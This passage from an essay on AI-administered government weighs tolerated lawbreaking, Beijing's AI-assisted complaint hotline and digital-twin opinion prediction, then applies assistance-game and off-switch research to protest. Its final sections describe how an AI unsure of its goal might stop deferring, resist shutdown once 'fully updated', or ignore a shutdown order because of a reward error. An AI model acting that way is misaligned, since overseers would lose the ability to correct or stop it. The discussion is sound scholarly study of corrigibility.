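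Another problem is that legislators wrote existing laws for imperfect enforcement. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, argues that they sometimes make the written law stricter than they want so that behaviour ends up close to what they want. For example, a council that wants traffic to move at 40 miles an hour, and expects drivers to exceed the limit by ten, will post a limit of 30. If a machine then holds everyone to 30, traffic will move ten miles an hour slower than the council wanted. Van Doren calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", and gives the example of a Maryland highway where anyone who kept to the posted 55 would risk being hit from behind.

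Supporters of full enforcement can answer that the council should post a limit of 40. They are right, but a city that automated enforcement before revising its laws would spend years enforcing rules that the people who wrote them considered too strict. Thomas (2024) goes further, arguing that even if the state had ample resources, and even leaving aside obviously unjust laws, it would have some duty not to enforce its own law, though other reasons could override that duty.

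### The analogy with genetic variation

Custers supports the case for slack in enforcement with an analogy from biology. A species with more genetic variation tends to survive better when its surroundings change, because some of its members may already suit the new conditions. In the analogy, the survival of the species corresponds to continued public support for the legal system, and disobedience and patchy enforcement supply the variation. Selection happens when legislators, judges and officials keep some rules and let others lapse. For example, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and some later repealed them.

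Custers concedes that evolution is not the same as improvement, since it favours whatever fits the conditions, and that most deviations from rules, like most mutations, do no good. These concessions weaken the argument considerably. If selection means fitting the values of whoever makes the decisions, it can just as easily produce a worse law. After 1877 Southern officials deviated from the constitutional ban on racial discrimination in voting, and the deviation lasted for most of a century because it suited the people in power. The analogy also doesn't show how much slack is enough, since Custers's advice to allow neither too much nor too little would apply to almost anything.

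Variation can also come from sources other than lawbreaking. Cities can copy each other, and legislatures can pass laws that expire unless renewed. An AI administrator could run thousands of trials, although in Lowmere it would judge them all by the same three indices.

A more modest version of the argument holds. Custers points out that systems which learn from data need exceptions to learn from, such as an ambulance that breaks the speed limit. If no hostel resident can go out after dark, Lowmere's administrator has no current data on what they would do outside, and it cannot check its safety forecast unless it lifts the curfew for a while. The administrator could accept this as a reason to enforce the law less strictly without changing its objective. But the argument is only about how to pursue that objective, not about whether the city should be weighing safety against these people's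 liberty at all.

### Virtues that law has by accident

Lazar better explains why slack is useful. A practical limitation can produce a moral benefit that nobody planned, which Lazar calls an accidental virtue. For example, because insurers could not predict who would fall ill, customers who stayed healthy subsidised those who fell ill. Genetic testing could end this subsidy, and a society that wanted to keep it would have to arrange it deliberately.

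Law has two virtues, publicity and resistibility. A government that relies on people to obey its rules has to tell them what the rules are, which lets them criticise those rules. People can also refuse to obey, and can do so in public, where others may join them. Lazar imagines a virtual society called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives and the software makes every forbidden act impossible, so punches never land and banned messages never arrive. The rulers do not need to publish any rules, because people comply whether or not they know them.

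Lazar adds that when people could disobey but don't, they give their government at least a minimal endorsement. This seems doubtful, since people also obey out of fear. Most enslaved people never ran away, and they were not endorsing slavery. The argument about publicity and resistibility does not depend on this claim. Publicity would be easier to restore than resistibility. A city could require its AI administrator to publish every rule it applied, but would find it much harder to justify deliberately leaving a rule breakable.

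Human officials can also resist from inside the government, and Livermore wants to preserve their objections and delays. A caseworker who meets a disability claimant can respond to the claimant's circumstances, and a permit official can take account of a neighbourhood's informal worries. Automating their offices removes these officials along with their prejudices. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose building AI systems to follow the law, but they accept that breaking the law is sometimes morally desirable and that systems that never resist it would create new and perhaps harder problems.

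Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, connects perfect enforcement to the ambition of a perfect law that leaves nothing to interpret. Other scholars have imagined replacing general rules with "micro-directives", such as a speed limit of 51.2 miles an hour for one driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Günther warns that the state would know every directive while each citizen knew only their own, so people could not put themselves in each other's place or act together. Günther also warns that people who never had to decide whether to follow a rule might lose the ability to judge rules.

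The bus example shows why the first warning is serious. If every passenger's phone had displayed a seat number, Montgomery could have segregated its buses without a sign or an ordinance, and passengers would have had to compare phones to find out. The second warning is more speculative, since people have long lived with locked doors and still know that burglary is wrong. Günther also admits that it would be hard to object to a car that keeps to the speed limit or will not start for a drunk driver, and concludes that the question is one of degree.

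In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) thinks that AI agents more capable than people could, for the first time, find and penalise even minor infractions, and that this could quash civil disobedience. It could also obstruct lawful reform, because people who set out to challenge a law might face penalties before they reached a court. This could have happened in Montgomery, where a grand jury indicted the bus boycott's leaders while the suit against segregation was still waiting for a hearing. An automated prosecutor could, within minutes, have charged everyone who stayed off the buses.

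### Whom slack protects

Slack in enforcement has protected the enemies of dissenters at least as well as it has protected dissenters. In September 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till. A few months later the men told a magazine that they had killed him. The jurors had the same power as the Philadelphia jury that acquitted the miller in 1851. For decades after 1877 federal officials mostly chose not to enforce Black citizens' right to vote. Someone could reasonably conclude that perfect enforcement of the Constitution and the murder laws would have done more for Black Southerners than any amount of tolerated disobedience.

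Gaps in enforcement also help causes that most defenders of civil disobedience dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions people who break anti-discrimination laws for reasons of conscience. Day to day, the gaps mainly benefit thieves, tax evaders and officials who take bribes.

This strong objection defeats any general claim that governments should leave laws unenforced, but it is a weaker argument for handing enforcement to a machine. Kolt points out that whoever controls the AI agents could direct them not to enforce certain laws. In 1955, a Mississippi government able to enforce every law would have fully enforced segregation and could still have let Till's killers go. Better detection does not make enforcement uniform, because somebody must still enforce the law against the people in charge.

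Lawmakers decide who counts as a victim, so an AI government could still enforce unjust laws in full if it compromised by strictly enforcing only the laws that protect victims and being lenient with the rest. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 treated the slaveholder as the injured party when an enslaved person escaped. An AI government applying this compromise in 1850 would have made every effort to capture people who had escaped slavery.

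It seems safer to treat detection and prevention differently. If the police detected every murder and every bribe, a prosecutor, judge and jury could still consider each case, and dissenters would lose little, although surveillance may discourage protest. If a machine made acts such as sitting, marching or voting impossible, there would be no case to consider. Drunk driving is a reasonable candidate for prevention because hardly anyone sincerely objects to the law against it. But deciding which laws to enforce through prevention is a political judgment, and an administrator with a fixed objective would have no special competence to make it.

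### Whether a legal right to protest would be enough

A government could legalise the protests it wants to allow and enforce all remaining laws, instead of tolerating lawbreaking. Custers calls a right to break the law an oxymoron and says any such right would have to be a right of enforcement officers not to enforce it. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) notes that constitutional law today does not formally recognise a right to resist in the sense that Protestant reformers gave it. Germany's constitution has included a right to resist since 1968, but only against people who try to abolish the constitutional order, and only as a last resort.

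An ordinary right to protest could still replace much indirect disobedience. Opponents of a war might achieve nearly as much with a permit to close a road for an afternoon as they would by blocking the road illegally. They would lose some of the disruption, which King saw as part of the purpose.

The right would help much less with direct disobedience. The students in Greensboro wanted to eat at the lunch counter, and a licence to picket outside would not have let them. Lowmere could permit a march against the curfew at noon, but the hostel residents want to show that they can walk about at night without harming anyone, which means breaking the curfew. The government also sets the limits of a legal right, as Birmingham's parade permits showed.

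Brownlee's proposal comes closer to serving the purpose of tolerated lawbreaking. Courts would accept two new defences, that the person acted from deep and sincere conviction, or that they responded reasonably to a threat to basic needs. Police would still arrest protesters and prosecutors would still charge them, but protesters could explain themselves in court, and some would go free. A Montgomery passenger whom a camera had caught in the wrong seat could have raised such a defence, but on the locked bus no passenger could commit the offence, so no court would hear it.

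## Whether a government that acts before people complain would make protest unnecessary

Protest is often a slow or dangerous way to tell a government that something is wrong. Hundreds of enslaved people died as a result of the Jamaican strike of 1831, and Black passengers in Montgomery stayed off the buses for more than a year. Many of the British women who wanted the vote in 1867 died before any woman could use it. Supporters of anticipatory government think an administrator could spare people such struggles by finding suffering early and ending it.

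Protest also favours people who have time, courage and friends. A night-shift worker with a sick parent is unlikely to occupy a clinic, and a migrant without papers has good reason to avoid the police. In Lowmere, an administrator that detected missed appointments and extra ambulance calls in the harbour district could reopen the night clinic before anyone thought of occupying it, and residents would benefit equally whether or not they would have protested.

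### Beijing's complaint hotline

The nearest working example is in Beijing. In the summer of 2017, a resident repeatedly phoned the city's 12345 hotline about a blocked storm drain outside her building. Nobody came for two weeks, and the local office cleared the drain only after her complaint spread on social media. Li, Zeng and Liu (2026), in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*, explain that it was safer for officials to prove that a job belonged to another agency than to do it. One official told them that his office treated the hotline as background noise until a case made headlines. Residents therefore had to protest, in a small way, to get problems like the blocked drain fixed.

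In January 2019 Beijing began a reform called "swift response to public complaints", or Jiesu Jiban. AI software now helps send each complaint to an office that must deal with it. Legal Daily's *走进北京12345热线大厅 感受接诉即办的数智与温度* (2026) describes a call its reporter listened to, in which a resident complained about construction noise. While the operator typed, an AI assistant looked up the relevant guidance, wrote a summary and suggested which office should act. When the call ended, the system sent a work order to the local street office.

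*Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing’s digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, 2024) follows one complaint from start to finish. A man the paper calls Mr Wang reported rubbish at a factory gate at 10:02 a.m. The order reached the town office's screens at 10:07, and staff accepted it at 10:11. They inspected the site the next day, and village officials then cleared the rubbish. Afterwards a hotline worker phoned Mr Wang to ask whether the office had contacted him and solved the problem, and whether he was satisfied.

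The answers to these questions make up the "Three Rates": response, resolution and satisfaction. The city uses them to rank its 343 street and town offices, and each month its party secretary names the ten best and the ten worst. The head of one low-ranked office had to explain the result in six interviews within a week. *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness* (Zhang, Zhai and Li, 2023) tracked 333 offices from February 2019 to December 2020. Low-ranked offices tended to improve the next month and high-ranked ones to ease off. Some of that may be chance, since a better month usually follows an unusually bad one.

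The hotline took 25.8 million requests in 2025 and has taken about 200 million since the reform began, according to Beijing News' *7年多 北京12345受理约2亿件诉求* (2026). Shen Binhua, who runs the city's data bureau, said the resolution rate had risen from 53% to 97% in six years, and the satisfaction rate from 65% to 97.3%. His figures appear in the Beijing Forum on Swift Response to Public Complaints' *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024).

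### Acting before the phone rings

Since 2021 the city has also searched old complaints for problems to fix in advance. It focuses on one theme each month, and broken or missing street lamps were among the first. Beijing Daily's *一条热线“跑”出城市治理新速度* (2026) reports that this programme has dealt with more than 70 problems and produced more than 500 policies. The hotline's software forecasts the number of calls to within 4%, and in heavy rain it picks out calls that suggest a flood risk. One street official told Li and colleagues that his office sends out inspectors in June to reduce noise calls in July. Two researchers writing for the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) call this "addressing complaints before they are raised", and mention plans for an "urban sentiment index".

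The results so far are mixed. Complaints about heating, water, electricity and school enrolment fell significantly in 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). But total requests rose by 12.9% that year to 24.2 million, compared with nearly 9 million in 2020. Some of the growth came from tourists and ticket buyers across China, who complain to Beijing because many travel firms register there. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues found that solving one request prompts more residents to call. The rising total is therefore not a sign of failure, but it doesn't suggest that people have less to complain about either.

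### How far to trust the figures

Almost everyone who reports these successes has an interest in them. The city calculates its own rates, and state media repeat them. *Beijing’s 12345 hotline offers global lessons in people-centered governance* (Shen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a foreign guest who found the hotline "like a real democracy". Wenzhao Li, a co-author of both the 2026 study and the ranking study, helps lead a research institute at Renmin University and has praised the reform at the city's forum. Even the more critical account by Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues draws on interviews from a project the city commissioned.

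Insiders' accounts can still be accurate, and the 2026 study is more candid than the press coverage. Li and colleagues interviewed 42 officials and staff and spent over 60 hours observing meetings and the call centre. They report that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from more than 20 days to fewer than five. Among complaints that needed several agencies, the share resolved jointly rose from 42% in 2017 to 78% in 2022. They give most of the credit to pressure from the Communist Party, which meant that a missed deadline hurt every agency involved. They expect that without that pressure the same software would mostly lead officials to manipulate the figures.

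They also warn that officials in Beijing itself may game the system, for example by closing a case within the seven-day limit with a quick fix that doesn't address the cause. They base this prediction more on theory and other research than on their own measurements. But the resolution rate could not rule it out, because that rate depends on what callers tell a government employee over the phone soon after the work is done.

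In autumn 2022, during the pandemic, callers flooded the hotline with complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care, which street offices had no power to resolve. That November, people in Beijing and other cities protested in the streets against the restrictions. Li and colleagues nevertheless put the overall resolution rate at 97% by the end of the year. Offices could have reached that rate by continuing to fix ordinary complaints, but in that case even a very high rate is little evidence that the government is resolving the grievances most likely to cause protest.

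The city had also changed how it scored pandemic complaints. A hotline employee told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues in 2021 that speed counted for 40% of an office's score on these complaints, compared with 20% for everyday ones, and that callers' satisfaction counted for only 20%. Like Lowmere's residents, callers had no say in the weights.

### How well AI predicts what a person thinks

Beijing forecasts how many people will call and what they will call about. A more ambitious administrator would need to know what individual people want, including those who never call. Researchers study this with "digital twins", language models that are given one person's earlier answers and used to predict that person's next ones.

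The best-known results are encouraging. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered when asked again two weeks later. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins scored 0.83 on a large American opinion survey, and 0.86 when they were also given survey answers. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.74. On economic games, where people make choices about money, the twins scored 0.66.

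*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much less favorable conclusion. It compared people with their digital twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. Accuracy measured how close each twin's answer came to the person's on the scale provided, with 1 as a perfect match. Correlation measured whether the twins' answers predicted who would answer higher or lower than other people.

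| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers score. Adding hundreds of personal answers to demographics barely improved accuracy, although it did improve the correlation. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they compared answers across questions for each person, so a twin can do well by giving popular answers. The lower correlation seems more relevant to a government that wants to find the people its policies fail, because it needs to know how those people differ from their neighbours.

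Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on a long-running Dutch survey. The best combination matched 53.6% of individuals' answers, compared with 47.8% for a model given no information about the person. Predictions were worst where people's answers varied most and for people who answered in unusual patterns. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that a model can have a low average error and still represent individuals poorly.

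Groups are easier to predict than individuals. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a small specialised model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 80.9% of the time. On new questions, moving about 3% of Opus 5.5's predicted answers would have made them match the real distribution.

The tests on individuals mostly used models weaker than the best of late 2026, so their figures may already be too low. But Jia and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered less than how varied people's answers were. This is a problem for anticipatory government because early dissenters give unusual answers. An administrator could have predicted public opinion on slavery almost perfectly and still missed the few Quakers who objected to it.

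### A perfect predictor in 1780

Suppose these problems disappear, and the British government of 1780 owns a machine that predicts without error how anyone in Britain would answer any question that day and what they would complain about. Ministers promise to act on its predictions.

A government looking for grievances in Britain in early 1780 would have heard about bread prices, taxes, the war in America and Catholics. That June, tens of thousands of people marched on Parliament to demand the repeal of a 1778 act that had relaxed some of the penalties on Catholics. Days of rioting followed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people. A government that acted early would have repealed the act in May, preventing the riots by taking rights away from a minority.

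In 1780, a machine built to anticipate complaints would have predicted few objections to the slave trade, and it would have been right. Quakers sent Parliament the first public petition against the trade in 1783, and mass petitions followed only years later. Most of the people who signed those would not have objected in 1780. The machine would also have found hardly any women asking for the vote.

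A defender could improve the machine by including the enslaved people in the colonies. They would have asked for freedom, but ministers already knew that from the large revolt in Jamaica in 1760. Ministers lacked a reason to give the answer any weight. Several million Britons used to cheap sugar might have outvoted several hundred thousand enslaved people if every person's preference counted equally, though the enslaved would probably have won if strength of feeling counted. Ministers would still have had to choose between these methods themselves, however accurate the machine's predictions were.

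The defender has a stronger case if the machine looks for suffering instead of opinions. It would have detected the deaths on slave ships at once, and ministers could have limited crowding on board in 1780, eight years before Parliament did. Anyone who values protest should admit that this would have been worth doing because it would have saved lives, but the slave trade would have continued on less crowded ships.

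### Who sorts the complaints

Critics of anticipatory government point out that officials sort complaints by the government's own aims before anyone acts on them. Beijing's hotline operators choose from 2,245 detailed categories and tag requests with policy slogans. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) defines the scheme as covering issues "within its administrative purview". The Chinese State Council's *China to further standardize, enhance 12345 hotline services* (2025) describes a national guideline for hotlines to solve "reasonable demands".

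A hotline official told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that unreasonable requests include demands that conflict with policy, such as challenges to school admissions or to the demolition of illegal buildings. Over the past decade the city has demolished a lot of housing, most of it migrants'. Li and colleagues describe as a success a case in which a resident reported an unauthorised building in an alley and the software alerted three agencies within minutes. A request to remove such a building is therefore reasonable, but a tenant's request to keep living in one may not be. Requests that the hotline classes as "sudden, collective, and extreme" go straight to the police and the local party committee.

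The defender can answer that every complaint service needs categories, including the American 311 lines that Beijing used as a model. AI could also group complaints by what callers say, so hundreds of objections to demolition would show up even if no category existed for them. Beijing's local officials could once ignore requests they considered unreasonable, but now they must write reports on them. China has a separate petition system for grievances against policy, though Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues note frequent reports of retaliation against people who use it.

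This is a good answer to the charge that the government would not detect the dissent. It does not help the tenant much, because officials would still be judging an objection to their own policy. A government that acts before people complain could probably remove the need for much dissent about means, where residents and officials both want the drain unblocked, but it would do less for people who dispute the city's goals.

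### Finding out what to ask for

Another objection is that people do not know all their demands in advance. They often discover what they are owed by contesting it, as freed people did when they bargained over the terms of their work. Montgomery's boycott organisers challenged segregation itself only after the city refused their first, milder requests. If the city had anticipated those requests and granted them in November 1955, the boycott might never have started, and the buses would have stayed segregated.

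The defender's best reply is that an administrator could predict what people would want after thinking it over. It could simulate a year of meetings, pamphlets and arguments, and act on the conclusions without anyone losing a job or going to jail. This would be far better than acting on what people happen to say on a given day.

But the conclusions would depend on who attended the simulated meetings and what they read. Britons who had spent a year reading Thomas Clarkson's evidence against the slave trade might have reached a different view from those who had spent it reading the planters' pamphlets. In 1780, ministers who thought the trade served British commerce would have chosen the reading list. It would also be hard to check whether the simulation was accurate. Beijing can compare its forecast of calls with the calls that come in, but if a simulated debate replaces the real one, there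 is no real debate to compare it with.

The defender could add that people also learn from schools, books and conversation, and would have more time for them if they spent less time fighting for basic services. This is true, and Philadelphia's Quakers did change their minds largely by arguing among themselves. But they were arguing about a rule they had the power to change. People have less reason to work out what they think if they know that an administrator will decide for them, however kindly.

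### Favours and rights

Even if the administrator gave people exactly what they would eventually have won by protesting, some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, would object that being given something is different from holding it by right. On their view, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master can change his mind. Beijing cleared Mr Wang's rubbish quickly, but he cannot vote out the officials responsible, whose careers depend on their superiors. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues borrow the phrase "responsiveness without accountability" for this arrangement. A benefit that depends on official goodwill can also end when officials no longer have a reason to provide it. For example, a government that pays welfare to calm likely protesters may stop paying once it no longer expects them to protest.

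The defender can reply that rights do little for people if nobody enforces them, as Black Southerners found after Reconstruction ended in 1877. Beijing wrote its deadlines for handling complaints into a city regulation in 2021, so an office that ignores a complaint now breaks a rule. Most people who phone about rubbish want it collected and do not much care whether they have a right to that.

A government that acts before people complain could make protests about rubbish collection unnecessary, but some people protest because they want the right to vote. James Mill relied on fathers and husbands to protect women's interests. A machine that accurately predicted women's wishes would have protected those interests better, but Susan B. Anthony would still have wanted to vote. An AI government could grant women the vote before they asked for it, but if it could withdraw the vote whenever its forecasts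 changed, women would have to organise to keep it.

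## Why an administrator unsure of its goal would want to hear protest

Lowmere's administrator can use dissent about means to improve its forecasts, but it has no use for dissent about ends. On the fourth view, its builders should therefore give it objective uncertainty, meaning it would be unsure which goal it ought to pursue and would assign probabilities to several. A march against the curfew would then be evidence about which goal is right.

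The idea comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The group was thinking more about robots and digital assistants than about governments, so its models fit protest imperfectly, and in some places badly.

### Assistance games and the off switch

Designers of AI systems usually specify a reward and build the system to maximize it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different arrangement, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what she wants, but the machine starts with only a prior, a set of probabilities over the rewards she might have, and revises it by watching what she does. Because they share the reward, both have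 a reason to help the machine learn what she wants.

Teaching may mean doing something that would otherwise be slightly foolish. In one example, a woman can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the machine can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Considering only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that concluded she wanted only staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the machine infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hostel residents who walk out after dark and wait for the police do something similar, giving up a quiet evening to show the administrator what matters to them.

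In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied this reasoning to a machine that people may want to stop. The machine has an action in mind, worth some amount U to the human, and it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait while the human, who does know U, either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A human who never makes mistakes lets it go ahead only when U is positive. By waiting, the machine gets the benefit of its good ideas and avoids the harm of its bad ones. Its gain from waiting is

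Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the machine's beliefs. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action might help and might also do harm.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, that is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree 60% of the time, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average. If Rob already knew her exact preference, it would gain nothing by asking.

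### What a protest is worth

Protesters cannot usually switch a government off. They can give it information, and the government then decides what to do. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before it decides:

Value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here e is something the decision-maker might observe, such as a protest or the absence of one, and a is an action it could take. The first term is the value it expects if it waits, observes e and then picks the best action. The second is the value it expects from the best action it could pick now. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the difference is never negative, provided that the information is free and the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly.

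Suppose Lowmere's administrator is now unsure of its objective and is considering a new policy. It thinks that, by whatever standard turns out to be right, the policy has a 0.8 chance of being good, worth +10, and a 0.2 chance of being bad, worth −30. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2 and dropping the policy is worth 0, so without more information the administrator goes ahead.

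The administrator could instead announce the policy and wait. If people protest with probability 0.1 when the policy is good and 0.6 when it is bad, a protest occurs with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. After a protest, the chance that the policy is bad rises to 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6. Going ahead would then be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 30 = −14, so the administrator stops. If nobody protests, the chance that the policy is bad falls to 0.1 and going ahead is worth 6. Listening is therefore worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8, which is 2.8 more than going ahead without waiting. Someone who always knew whether the policy was good, and had an off switch, would raise the value to 8, so protest provides a little under half of the possible gain of 6.

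Now suppose the city punishes protesters and both protest rates fall tenfold, or makes protest impossible.

| | Protest tolerated | Protest punished | Protest impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a protest | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Chance the policy is bad, after a protest | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |
| Chance the policy is bad, after silence | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Expected value | 4.80 | 2.28 | 2.00 |

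Protests are now rare, though each one is as informative as before, and silence is almost worthless as evidence. An administrator that ignored the effect of its own punishments would take silence to mean a 10% chance of a bad policy when the real chance was 19%. The example assumes that punishment deters people equally whether the policy is good or bad. Punishment that mainly deterred people with weak grievances could make protest more informative.

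Real protests also block roads and take up police time. With these numbers, the administrator would do better to tolerate protest than to punish or prevent it as long as each protest did less than 14 points of harm, which is the expected loss the administrator avoids by stopping the policy. That is more than the policy is worth even when it is good, so the administrator would put up with a lot of disruption because doing so serves its own goal.

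The administrator tolerates protest because it is unsure whether the policy is good. If it were certain, no protest could change its mind, so the value of information would be zero and every march would be a pure loss. Lowmere's original administrator is in that position whenever people dispute the weights.

### Grievances missing from the administrator's list

Good's proof shows that the administrator will expect to gain by listening, given its own beliefs. But its prior may give the true goal zero probability, and then no evidence can raise that probability.

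Suppose the council makes the administrator unsure how to weigh income, health and safety but gives it no other goals. Hostel residents march against a curfew that raises safety by 3 points and lowers income by 1. The marchers could be right only if a point of income mattered more than three times as much as a point of safety. The administrator might conclude that people care a great deal about money, pay the residents some compensation and keep the curfew. If the curfew cost no income, no weighting could justify lifting it, and the administrator would conclude that the marchers were mistaken. Similarly, a machine that gave no weight to the interests of enslaved people might have concluded that the Britons who gave up West Indian sugar in 1792 no longer liked it.

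*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows the same problem in simulations. A human who sometimes made mistakes gave orders, and a machine decided whether to obey by estimating which features of the outcome she cared about. When the machine's list of features was too short, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a machine that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the list made it obey more often, but it still did better than the machine that always obeyed. This suggests that a council should list too many possible goals rather than too few.

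They also suggest how a machine could discover that its list is too short. It obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are, and checks how often its own estimates would have led it to disobey. If it would often have disobeyed, the list is probably missing something and the machine should go on obeying. In Lowmere, a run of protests that no weighting could explain would be a similar warning. This seems to me the most practical answer, but Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the test fails if the machine cannot distinguish between two actions. For example, an administrator that logged protest marches as ordinary curfew violations would miss the warning.

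A longer list of goals also makes the calculation harder. Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas the assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) handled about 10^400 in a game like Minecraft. Even a list that long could omit equal standing, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that computing the best joint strategy is still generally too slow for a machine to do while it is helping someone. For one version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that efficient methods cannot guarantee more than about 63% of the best achievable reward, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false.

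*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper objection that people may have no true formula for the machine to discover. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that some values have no common measure, and if liberty and safety are among them, no such formula exists. A machine unsure which formula is right still assumes that one of them is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds by modelling people who cannot rank every pair of outcomes. That is more realistic, but it leaves open what a government should do when its citizens cannot rank the options.

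### Protest that the administrator explains away

An administrator with the right goal on its list may still distrust the people telling it about that goal. In the worked example, it stops because it believes that people rarely protest against good policies. If it believed instead that activists would protest against almost any policy, and put the chance of protest against a good one above 0.45, a protest would no longer change its decision and listening would have no value.

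Neth shows that even slight distrust can make asking worse than acting. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, with her value for it anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice answers truthfully. If Rob thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will misrepresent what she wants, booking without asking is the better choice. Neth adds that listening is different from deferring. Rob might want to hear Alice's answer and then ignore it, as governments often do with public consultations.

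Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

where π′(U) is how sharply the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and when her decisions track the truth, and less when it is confident and expects her to overrule it. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

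A government should sometimes ignore protesters, such as the anti-Catholic crowd of June 1780. Neth argues that whether the machine ignores the right people depends on its prior, and that a good prior may be as hard to write down as a good objective. The approach was meant to spare designers from having to write down a good objective. A council that regarded migrants as troublemakers could build that view into the prior of an administrator designed to learn what people value, and the administrator would then learn nothing from the migrants in the hostels.

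The administrator may also have information that protesters lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that can see whether some code suits old or new computers, while its user knows only which computer she has. If the assistant always asks before running the code, their expected score is 1. If it asks only when the code is for new computers, their expected score rises to 1.75, because running old code on a new computer does little harm. Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer to her. An administrator with very good surveillance could conclude that it never needs to defer to protesters.

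### Learning enough to stop listening

The administrator in the worked example also learns from silence. One year without protest cuts the chance that the policy is bad from 20% to 10%, and a second cuts it to just under 5%. A protest in the third year would raise it only to about 23%. Continuing would still be worth slightly more than stopping, so the administrator would stop only if there were a second protest the following year.

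This is sensible if its model of protest is correct. But critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, think it points to a serious flaw, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. *Updated deference* explains that a machine unsure of its goal has a better option than letting people switch it off. It can keep watching them until it has learned all it can from their behaviour, and then pursue the resulting goal without deferring to anyone. A machine that foresaw this would have a reason to resist being switched off today. Doubts that no observation could settle would not make it defer, because it would average over the remaining possible goals and act as if it had a fixed one.

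An administrator might be sure that Lowmere's people want some mix of income, health and safety, and unsure only about the proportions. If residents demanded that the council shut it down for ignoring equal standing, the administrator would have good reason to ask which mix they preferred, but no reason to allow the shutdown.

In Carey's numerical example, a machine has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function, and it does not account for this possibility. In half of those cases, the error makes a disastrous action look attractive and the machine ignores an instruction to shut down, causing a loss of 50. This lowers the expected result by 2.5, and the maximum gain is only 2, so no human strategy makes the machine worth using. If the programmers force it to obey the shutdown instruction, the expected result rises to 0.9, but the problem returns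 if the machine can find a way around the shutdown button.

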